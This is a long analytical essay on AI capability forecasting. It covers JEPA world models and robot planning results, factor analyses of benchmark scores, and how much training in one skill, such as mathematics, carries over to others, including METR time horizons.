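Here sₓ and s_y are the two representations, and *z* stands for whatever *x* doesn't reveal, such as which way the ball bounces. Changing *z* gives different possible futures. The encoder can drop the leaves from s_y, so the predictor doesn't have to account for them. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes this as a change from asking what the world will look like to asking which representations are consistent with what the system has observed.

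If the encoder gave every video the same representation, the error in the formula would be zero, but the system would have learned nothing. Training therefore also has to make each representation keep as much information as possible about its own segment, and to limit the information in *z*, which could otherwise contain the answer.

LeCun wants to stack such predictors. A low-level one might predict a cook's hand movements over a fraction of a second, while a higher-level one might predict that the cook will mix a batter, fry it and flip the crêpe. Stacking them would make long plans manageable. With ten options at each step, there are 1,000 three-step plans but 10^18 plans of 18 steps, so a planner needs some way to choose the main stages first.

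Working with representations has a drawback. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, notes that a JEPA produces no picture for a person to inspect, and that programs can't interpret its output unless they have learned to.

### What JEPA systems have achieved

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the system predict representations of the hidden parts. They then left the encoder unchanged and used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second network to predict how the scene's representation will change when the robot's arm moves.

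The system plans from a picture of the goal. It tries out 800 possible actions in its world model and keeps those that bring the predicted representation closest to the goal's. It then samples new actions near them and repeats this process ten times. The arm makes the resulting movement, and the system plans again. The team tested it in two laboratories that had contributed none of the training data, with ten trials per task in each. For comparison, they tested Octo, a model that learns to imitate demonstrations.

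| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, a model that generates video, to plan in the same way. It took four minutes per action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. This supports LeCun's case against generating video, at least for planning. V-JEPA 2's results are still modest as robotics. Each attempt to move a cup took 18 actions and nearly five minutes. The team had to try several camera positions to find one that worked, and for picking and placing they gave the system pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final one.

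Zholus and colleagues removed those intermediate pictures. Their RoboJEPA models range from 22 million to 8 billion parameters and were trained on data from 12 kinds of robot. Given only a picture of the final state, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it in 27%. A model half the size scored 60%, 30% and 21%. A competing system, π0.5, follows written instructions and had extra training on data from the same kind of robot. It succeeded at picking and placing 53% of the time but almost never at the two simpler tasks. Zholus and colleagues suspect this is because verbs like "lift" are rare in its training data. The comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that a JEPA is already the best method for picking and placing, the hardest of the three tasks.

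RoboJEPA's more important result for forecasters is that its prediction error falls along a smooth curve as training computation increases. The team fitted the curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it accurately predicted the errors of the larger ones. In simulation, the abilities appeared in a consistent order:

| Ability | Training operations needed |
|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | about 10^20 |
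| Move while holding an object | about 3 × 10^20 |
| Reach around an obstacle | 10^21 to 10^22 |
| Push an object toward a target | about 10^22 |

So physical skill also seems to grow with scale, and someone could hold the physical-world view while expecting progress as steady as the general-ability view predicts. The largest run used 9.5 × 10^22 operations, less than a tenth of the outside estimates for GPT-4, so future runs could use much more computation. But the same curve flattens, and Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to the lowest error possible with their present data and training method. They lowered that limit by improving the method, not just enlarging the model: they trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two.

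### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun often supports his case in talks by comparing the amount of data that a language model and a young child receive. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow of data from the eyes at about two megabytes a second:

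- text: 20 to 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes
- sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

A small child has already seen around 100 terabytes of data, about as much as nearly all the public text on the internet contains. LeCun concludes from this that text alone can't lead to human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. A child staring at a wall receives two megabytes a second, the same as one watching a busy street. If only one byte in a hundred from the eyes is new, compared with one in four from text, the child's total falls to about 1.2 terabytes and the text total to between 15 and 23. LeCun replies that redundancy is useful because a system learns the structure of the world from how one moment resembles the next. That is a fair point about learning, but bytes are still a poor basis for the comparison,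 because his own architecture is designed to discard most of the detail they count.

People who have been blind from birth are a harder problem for the argument. They never receive the 115 terabytes, yet they learn to speak, reason and find their way around. Their example shows that intelligence doesn't need a huge quantity of visual data, but it leaves open whether intelligence can develop without any senses, since they still hear, touch and move.

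Many current models also learn from images and video, not just text. V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake, and still dropped or missed the cup in a fifth of its attempts. The clips were low in resolution, and the system couldn't influence what happened in them, whereas children can influence what they see. Even so, V-JEPA 2 should have done much better if AI mainly lacked hours of seeing, so the brain's way of learning probably matters more than the amount it sees.

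LeCun's data comparison also weakens his driving example. A 17-year-old learner has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours, so the 20 hours of lessons build on a great deal of experience. Measuring how efficiently a language model learns raises the same difficulty, because one must decide whether to count its pretraining.

### A body, sensory data or a world model

Supporters of the physical-world view may mean that intelligence needs a body, that it needs sensory data, or that it needs a predictive world model. These claims are independent. Brooks insisted on a body and rejected internal models of the world. LeCun considers a world model essential but expects a machine to build it mostly by watching and only occasionally by acting.

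The argument that intelligence requires a body is weakest for mental work. GPT-6 Astra has no body, yet it learned unfamiliar game worlds in fewer moves than most people. If a body were necessary, AGI would have to wait for robots cheap and sturdy enough to practise in large numbers. Gathering enough experience would be less of an obstacle than it looks, since 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day would collect a four-year-old's 16,000 hours of experience every day. Some people may also include physical work in their definition of AGI without believing that thinking requires a body. Under that definition, the need for robotics puts AGI further away, but AI could take over office work long before AGI arrives.

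A need for sensory data would add much less time. Huge amounts of video already exist, and developers may not have to build new models from scratch to use it. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder, which had learned without any text, to a language model. The combined model set a record for its size by scoring 84% on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. The remaining work would mostly be finding better ways to learn from video and paying for the computation.

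The need for a world model is the most plausible of the three claims and the hardest to turn into a timeline estimate. The need extends beyond physical things, since an agent about to delete a folder should be able to predict which programs will stop working. If Agüera y Arcas is right that predicting text well requires knowledge of the world, language models already have a partial world model, and further training may improve it. If LeCun is right that a world model requires a different architecture, the timeline depends on research whose duration nobody can predict. Meta AI suggested in 2022 that training world models might be the main challenge in AI for decades.

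One way to judge between them is to test how far ahead a system can predict the results of its own actions in unfamiliar surroundings. Small errors add up, so a model that gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors, will correctly predict all of a 10-step plan 82% of the time, but all of a 100-step plan only 13% of the time. If language models became able to carry out steadily longer plans without checking each result, that would support Agüera y Arcas's view, whether the steps were arm movements or computer commands.

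## Whether one ability explains why AI test scores rise together

Language models may already contain a partial world model, or developers may have to build one for them. A similar question arises for every ability that current systems lack. If one underlying ability produces all the others, the missing ones should appear as models improve overall. Otherwise, developers have to work on each one separately. Since 2023, researchers have looked for an answer by analyzing test scores with methods that psychologists developed for people, treating each AI model as a pupil and each benchmark as a school subject.

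Most of these researchers use parallel analysis to decide how many dimensions are needed to describe the scores. They generate random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keep a dimension of the real data only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding dimension of the random data.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied early systems such as GPT-3 on tasks ranging from news summaries to school arithmetic. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took their models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Two newer analyses use scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis: Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability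 or Many?*

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | a general factor with 66%, and a smaller one for knowledge and reading |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | one factor with 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | one dimension with 79% |

The three factors in the smallest study correspond to comprehension, predicting text and reasoning. The analysis covered only 29 models and fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum. The factors also correlated with one another (0.22 to 0.51), so a more general factor could underlie all three. One result does suggest a conflict between abilities. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) but predict ordinary text worse (−0.50), although few users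 need them to do the latter.

The larger samples point to one dominant dimension, stronger than the general factor in people. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Part of the difference comes from test length. A model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, and longer tests contain less chance variation. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also rather similar. Three measured factual knowledge and correlated at 0.98 to 0.99, and none measured spatial ability, memory or speed.

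Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning the knowledge and skill a model acquired in training. Chollet draws a similar distinction between skill and intelligence. Factor analysis can't settle which one the factor reflects, because the scores don't show how much practice each model needed.

Epoch AI's correlations between 17 benchmarks suggest more simply that one dimension matters most. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. If mathematics and coding were entirely separate abilities, the second figure should be much lower. However, the individual correlations are rough because some pairs of tests had only five models in common.

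### "Claudiness" and two possible worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component of the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) accounts for about half the variance, and that all the main tests have positive weights in it. That share is smaller than in the other analyses, perhaps because the tests include video and the operation of computers. A second, much smaller component is positive for models that do well at long tasks with software and badly at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models.

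The essay discusses two possible explanations for why one dimension dominates AI test scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and each takes completely separate work, but scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers pay to improve them all at once.

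The scores alone aren't enough to tell which of these two worlds is the real one. As in the earlier example of rich and poor laboratories, a large budget spread over ten unrelated projects can raise ten scores together, just as a single ability would. The scores would differ between the two worlds only if a developer did something different, such as doubling its spending on coding alone. All ten scores would then rise in the deep world, but only the coding score would rise in the contingent one.

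Epoch AI regards Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The evidence is weak, since the second component was only borderline statistically significant. It is also dated, because the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 has since formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That could mean that Anthropic invested in mathematics or that a more capable model became good at it anyway.

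The history of AI includes evidence for both narrow and general ability, from game-playing programs that could do nothing else to language models that replaced many specialised systems. More recently, developers have spent heavily on practice environments for particular industries, which they would have little reason to do if one ability improved performance on every task equally. But they might be buying this practice because it also improves performance on other tasks.

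In the contingent world, a rising ECI is no reason to expect progress on abilities that developers have neglected, although progress could still be fast on any ability a company chooses to fund. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to improving everything at once, as long as growth and investment keep paying for it.

### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Newer models are better than old ones at almost everything, so any sample that covers several years will contain strong correlations. If two tests correlate with each other at *r*, and each correlates with the release date at *d*, the correlation between them among models of the same age is:

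(*r* − *d*²) / (1 − *d*²)

With *r* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.7, this comes to 0.61.

Zhu found that release dates accounted for half the variation in the general factor. Correcting for them reduced the factor's share of the variance the tests have in common from 74.5% to just under 60%. Krakauer removed the trend over time from five tests taken by 19 models, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, corrected for model size instead, and the average correlation between 19 language and reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

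In all three analyses, a weaker general pattern remained after the corrections. Among models of similar age or size, those that did well on one test still tended to do well on others. The corrections may remove too much of the pattern, because if a single ability has grown with time and model size, subtracting their effects also subtracts some of that ability.

Shared training data is harder to correct for. Krakauer points out that most language models learn from much the same internet text. A model that has absorbed more of that text will probably know more history and more chemistry, so its scores in both subjects would rise together. A person who read a whole encyclopaedia would improve in a similar way, without necessarily getting better at thinking.

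Developers also know the main benchmarks and try to do well on them. A laboratory that prepares for ten of these tests before a release will raise all ten scores, even if the tests measure separate skills. Schoolchildren revise for exams too, but AI developers can also redesign the model itself between tests.

The choice of tests also likely makes scores correlate more strongly than they would on a fair sample of mental tasks. Zhu left out the only test with images because too few models had a score on it. Ilić and Gignac dropped questions where success didn't correlate with success on the rest of the test, which is common practice in psychology. A whole benchmark on which strong models did no better than weak ones would probably look faulty, and few people would adopt it.

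Another problem is that many supposedly different models are closely related. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, many of which were modified copies or combinations of a few originals. Treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 to reduce this problem. Their larger samples gave very similar results, so near-copies alone don't explain the general factor they found.

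### Whether the general factor is weakening

If developers have begun to specialise, the general factor should shrink. To check this, Krakauer divided models into four periods and analysed each separately. The tests covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
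| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, all the laboratories in the second period were following the same recipe of larger models and more data, so test scores improved together. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 then did especially well on hard mathematics and science, and the general factor split apart. The paper's title calls this a "rise and fall".

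The last figure is weak evidence for this story. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) explains that *n* models can differ along at most *n* − 1 dimensions. With four models, the first component's share therefore can't be lower than a third, and chance will usually make it much higher. Krakauer's randomly shuffled scores for seven models gave a share of 64% or more about one time in twenty, and this would happen more often with four. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* treats the four-model result as descriptive and doesn't test its significance, because four models are too few.

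The evidence for a decline is stronger across five tests that include graduate-level science questions. The first component's share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer considers this a real divergence between models because all the models in a period were released within about a year, which limits the effect of any trend over time.

With only seven models, two tests that correlate at 0.90 could plausibly have a true correlation anywhere from 0.46 to 0.99. The average score on the five tests also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach full marks, more of the differences between them come from chance, and the correlations weaken even if one ability still drives all the scores. Parallel analysis found no second factor in either period.

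Krakauer also looks for trade-offs between abilities by subtracting the first component from the scores of all 19 models. Seven of the ten correlations between the five tests were then negative, and their average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as improvement in one ability at the expense of another.

Most of the negative correlation that appears after subtracting the first component comes from the arithmetic of the subtraction. All five tests have nearly equal weights in that component, so subtracting it leaves roughly how far each score lies above or below the model's own average. Those differences must add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero correlate at −1/4 on average, even if no ability harms another. When Krakauer removed only the trend over time, all ten correlations stayed positive. The correlations between particular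 pairs may be more informative than the average. After the first component was subtracted, competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming.

The general factor shows no sign of having collapsed in later data. Zhu's scores date from July 2026, long after reasoning models became common, and the first component still accounts for 79% of the variance. But the tests and the mix of models differ too much to compare this figure exactly with Krakauer's percentages.

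### Describing models with more than one number

Smaller dimensions can still matter when one dominates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, acknowledges that a single number can't fully describe a model, because one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images.

Hardy and colleagues compared six arrangements of abilities and adopted one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They also tested how well each arrangement distinguished right answers from wrong ones in data not used to fit it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The arrangement they adopted and one with six unconnected factors both scored 0.95, while a general factor alone scored 0.90. The unconnected factors matched the overall pattern of correlations less well, but their score shows that good predictions on familiar benchmarks don't require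 assuming a general ability.

Zhu held out one entire benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. With the simpler, linear methods, which predicted best, three factors did slightly better than one, reducing the squared error by 0.037 on a scale where each test has a variance of 1. With methods based on decision trees, one factor did better. Zhu also checked whether the four benchmarks that imitated paid professional work measured something distinct, and found that they didn't form a factor of their own. This is some evidence against a sharp divide between academic tests and practical work, although even realistic benchmarks are tidier than actual jobs.

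All these analyses compare models only with other models. Including people makes a single scale much harder to defend, because such a scale would have to rank people and models in the same order on every test. Most people easily solve the abstract puzzles in the ARC tests but do little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern.

An extension of the ECI from August 2026 therefore uses four abilities instead of one, and includes nine levels of human performance, from an average person to a committee of experts. Each benchmark gives its own weight to each ability. The weighted total goes through an S-shaped curve like the ECI's, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The benchmarks most closely tied to each ability suggest what it represents:

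| Ability | Typical tests | Best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | ARC puzzles | probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | graduate science questions | above every human level |
| Long practical tasks | software projects, freelance work | about level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question-answering | largely solved benchmarks | unknown, since nobody had tested the newest models on them |

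The four-ability version predicted held-out scores far better than a one-ability version. But only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the analysis included extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. Even with these assumptions, four runs out of ten placed the human levels differently, with the best models still below the average person in abstract reasoning.

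If the trends continue, AI will match a subject expert in abstract reasoning in spring 2027 and overtake a committee of experts at long practical tasks in mid-2027. The analysis didn't include GPT-6 Astra, which appeared a few days later and did very well on the newest ARC test, so the abstract reasoning forecast may already be out of date.

Other researchers start from a list of abilities instead of deriving the list from test scores. The ADeLe Team, a group of evaluation researchers, argues that factor analysis needs a stable population and a wide variety of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling such tests for people, whose abilities have much the same structure from one generation to the next. AI researchers have neither a comparable set of tests nor a stable population, which may explain why different studies find one, two or three factors.

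ADeLe defines 18 abilities in advance, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of various sciences. Questions are rated against a written guide for how much of each ability they demand. A model's success rates at different levels of demand form its ability profile, which is compared with the demands of a new question to predict the model's chance of success. In a test with 15 models, predictions for unfamiliar kinds of task scored between 0.73 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those models all date from early 2025 or before, so measuring current systems may require higher levels of demand.

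The ratings also help explain why benchmark scores correlate. When the ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks were meant to measure with what their questions required, the best match was 40%, and nine benchmarks had a match of zero. Several supposed reasoning tests also required a good deal of knowledge. Tests with different names may therefore draw on many of the same abilities, which is how Thomson explained the correlations between people's test scores.

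ADeLe's profiles can show where a model is weak, but scores on the 18 scales may still share a cause. One improvement in training could raise all of them, just as growth increases a child's height, weight and shoe size.

### A test that nobody trained for

Epoch AI proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general dimension. If one deep ability explains why test scores rise together, they should, even though no developer has worked on the skill. If the cause is contingent, there is no particular reason to expect the models to do well on it, and their ranking would have little to do with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

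It is hard to know which tasks are unfamiliar to a model, because developers rarely disclose everything in their training data. A task that seems strange to a person may be familiar to the model. A fair trial would also have to include skills on which models turn out to do well. Epoch AI suspects that tests attract attention mainly when the best models fail them, and a collection of such tests would make general ability look weaker than it is.

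Haznitrama and colleagues tested models on Raven's matrices, a classic intelligence test in which a person works out the missing pattern in a grid of images. The models' scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks. Such results can be difficult to interpret, even though this one looks like clear evidence of a separate ability.

But the study tested only ten models, and with so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.57 to 0.68. The puzzles are also famous, so developers may well have trained their models on similar ones. And the separate ability may be vision rather than reasoning. When the researchers presented puzzles of the same type in text form, the best models matched or beat a small group of people, who found the text version much harder than the pictures.

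Testing more models would make the estimate much more precise. With 20 unrelated models, a measured correlation of 0.7 would imply a true value of roughly 0.37 to 0.87, while a test that had nothing to do with general ability would seldom produce a correlation above 0.44. The models would need to be of similar age, because improvement over time would otherwise create a correlation by itself. Finding 20 recent, unrelated models may be the hardest part, since only a handful of companies train the leading systems from scratch.

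Tracking when models improve could be even more revealing than a single set of scores. Researchers could keep such a test secret while several generations of models appeared, then publish some practice questions. Steady gains before publication would support the deep reading. If scores stayed flat until publication and then rose only for models from companies that used the questions, that would support the contingent reading. Once the questions were public, however, the test could no longer measure an untrained skill, so the next trial would need a new test.

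## Whether learning in one area carries over to others

Test scores that rise together may have one common cause or many separately funded ones, and more scores of the same kind won't show which. Researchers can learn more by training a model in one subject, testing it in others, and measuring how much of the gain carries over. That share is the *s* in the earlier example, in which a laboratory took anywhere from one to six years to develop six abilities. It matters because developers have concentrated on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. That work would also advance law, management and research only if *s* were large.

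The longer the list of abilities, the more *s* matters. If each ability would take a year alone and passes the same share to all those still waiting, *N* abilities take:

total years = (1 − (1 − s)^N) / s

With no carry-over, 100 abilities take 100 years and 1,000 take 1,000 years. With a carry-over of one tenth, both take 10 years, because the total can never exceed 1/*s*. So even a modest carry-over would greatly reduce the work, provided it reached every other ability. The experiments give some reason to doubt that it does.

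### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared copies of one pretrained model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B-Base, that were trained on the same mathematics problems in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a copy learned to reproduce a larger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, a copy wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was right. The paper tested the copies on mathematics, on other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medicine) and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

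| Average score (%) | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind the figure average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning added 26.1 points in mathematics and 20.8 in other reasoning, but the ratio of the two gains, 80%, overstates how much the learning carried over. Two thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Copies trained by supervised fine-tuning did even better on that test while getting worse at programming, so the original model was probably failing it for some reason that almost any training would fix, such as not giving its answers in the required form. On the other three tests, the average gain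 was 9.5 points, or 36% of the gain in mathematics. Programming improved by 10.9 points and medicine by only 2.6.

Even 36% would be a lot in a forecast, but the copy trained to imitate worked solutions lost more than half its score on tasks that need little reasoning. Carry-over therefore depends on how developers train a model as well as on which subjects they choose. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried the gains into other fields. Training method predicted carry-over more consistently than model size or design did.

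Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model less, because it strengthens solutions the model could already produce. It mostly altered the use of connecting words such as "But" and "So", whereas supervised fine-tuning also altered many words unrelated to the mathematics. A habit of stopping to reconsider a step would help with programming too, so training in one subject could at least plausibly help in another this way.

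### Gains that stay where they are

Some results from 2026 are less encouraging. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained AI agents in one small simulated world and tested them in others. One of these worlds was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. After 150 training steps, success at Sokoban had risen by 35.7 points, and after 300 steps by 68.4. Success elsewhere hardly moved:

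| Success rate (%) | After 150 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 20.0 | 17.5 |
| Online shopping | 34.0 | 36.9 |
| Science experiments | 13.0 | 9.7 |

The second half of the training raised the agents' Sokoban scores by nearly 33 points but lowered their scores in the other worlds by an average of one point. The agents had apparently learned whatever general skill they could from the puzzle early on. The choice of practice also mattered, as agents trained on science experiments came first or joint first in all three of the other worlds.

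*Gym-V* (2026) ran a similar experiment with tasks that involve pictures. The researchers trained a model on one of six categories at a time and held back two tasks from every category for testing. Training on the cognition category had the broadest benefits, scoring 33.1 on the study's measure of breadth. Training on geometry had the narrowest, at 17.1, and made the model worse at some other tasks. The worst cases occurred because the model had learned a default strategy that worked in training but was wrong elsewhere. Carry-over between games of many moves was weaker still.

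Pretraining seems to influence which subjects benefit. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a review of training environments, reports that subjects with little coverage in pretraining, such as abstract logic, show minimal benefit across domains. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a related pattern in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, with 5,000 problems in each. Training in another subject disturbed mathematics and science more easily than it did logic and puzzles. Perhaps reinforcement learning mainly draws out and rearranges what a model absorbed in pretraining, so performance changes more, for better or worse, in subjects that pretraining covered heavily.

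If so, transfer would be strongest where written material is plentiful and weakest in work that people rarely write down. That would make forecasting much harder than a single value of *s* would, since the last gaps before AGI may well be in the second group. But all these models are small by current standards, and each learned from a narrow set of problems. Leading developers train much larger models on many subjects at once, and these experiments don't rule out that a larger model might learn more of what those subjects have in common.

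### The time horizon

Outsiders can't retrain a leading model on mathematics alone to see how its bookkeeping changes, but they can check whether different skills improve at the same speed. This comparison needs a common unit, and METR uses human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

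METR fits the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index, but takes difficulty from a stopwatch:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here *h* is the horizon, *t* is the time a person needs, and *β* determines how much harder a task becomes when its length doubles. On METR's original software tasks, *β* averaged about 0.6. At that value, a model has a 35% chance of success on tasks twice as long as its horizon and an 80% chance on tasks about a fifth of its horizon.

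In early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Citing a report by The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) states that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold a year.

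The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

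### Different levels, similar speeds

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the measure to nine benchmarks. In science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The levels are now badly out of date, since software horizons have grown more than fifteenfold since GPT-5, but the comparison of growth rates is still useful.

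If two skills double equally fast, the gap between them is a fixed delay. A skill with a horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, and at four months per doubling that is just under two years. If the weaker skill doubled only every 20 months, matching the stronger skill's present level would take more than nine years. Tesla's self-driving software improved at about this slower rate. (It is a separate system from the language models, though, so its pace is poor evidence about transfer within one model.)

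Similar rates of improvement, like scores that rise together, could come from strong transfer between skills or from an industry that invests in every skill at once. The sample also favors tasks that are easy to train for. METR notes that benchmarks are cheap to run and score, which makes training for them easier, and that they mostly leave out the skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, or three years at the present pace, but only if the neglected skills improve at that pace too.

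### From checkable work to judgement

Work that a computer can't grade is a harder test of transfer because developers can't easily train models for it directly. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including designing new AI evaluations, for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

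Yet the same article reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This fits a little awkwardly with the previous finding, although a design can be competent without being one a researcher would use. For judging transfer, the improvement matters more than the level. If developers had no good way to train for this kind of judgement, much of the year's progress probably came from training on something else. But they may have found ways to train for it, such as paying experts to grade the results, which would make the progress weaker evidence of transfer.

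The gap is also large for ordinary work inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's agents perform in its own research, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the 80% horizons implied by benchmark scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure, which he calculates at around 12 minutes, and 41 times as long as Google's, which he calculates at around 9 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict.

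An 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no one could complete, a criticism that Naam also discusses. Suppose 15% of employees' requests are impossible or too vague. To succeed 80% of the time overall, a model must then succeed on 94% of the rest, and with METR's usual slope this alone makes the horizon about five times shorter. That would account for a good part of a 33-fold gap but not all of it, and it wouldn't explain slow growth. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The slow growth matters more to a forecaster than the size of the gap, because a widening gap between tidy and messy work means that progress on tidy work carries over poorly, while a constant one is only a delay.

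### Buying practice for one industry at a time

Developers buy practice environments for particular industries, each with a task, some tools and a way of scoring the outcome. One for accounting might contain a mock company's invoices and a program that checks the finished books. Epoch AI considers these purchases somewhat stronger evidence for separate abilities than the differences between Anthropic's models and others.

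But strong transfer also makes an environment more valuable. If 100 kinds of work are each ten points short of human level, an environment that closes one gap yields ten points without transfer. If a tenth of that gain carries over to each of the other 99 kinds, the environment yields 109. A company that believed in transfer might therefore spend heavily on its first environments, so large budgets today fit either belief. However, with this much transfer, the earlier purchases would have closed almost all of the hundredth gap, whereas without transfer the hundredth environment would be worth as much as the first. So total spending is a weaker sign than whether developers still need a new environment for each new industry after buying dozens.

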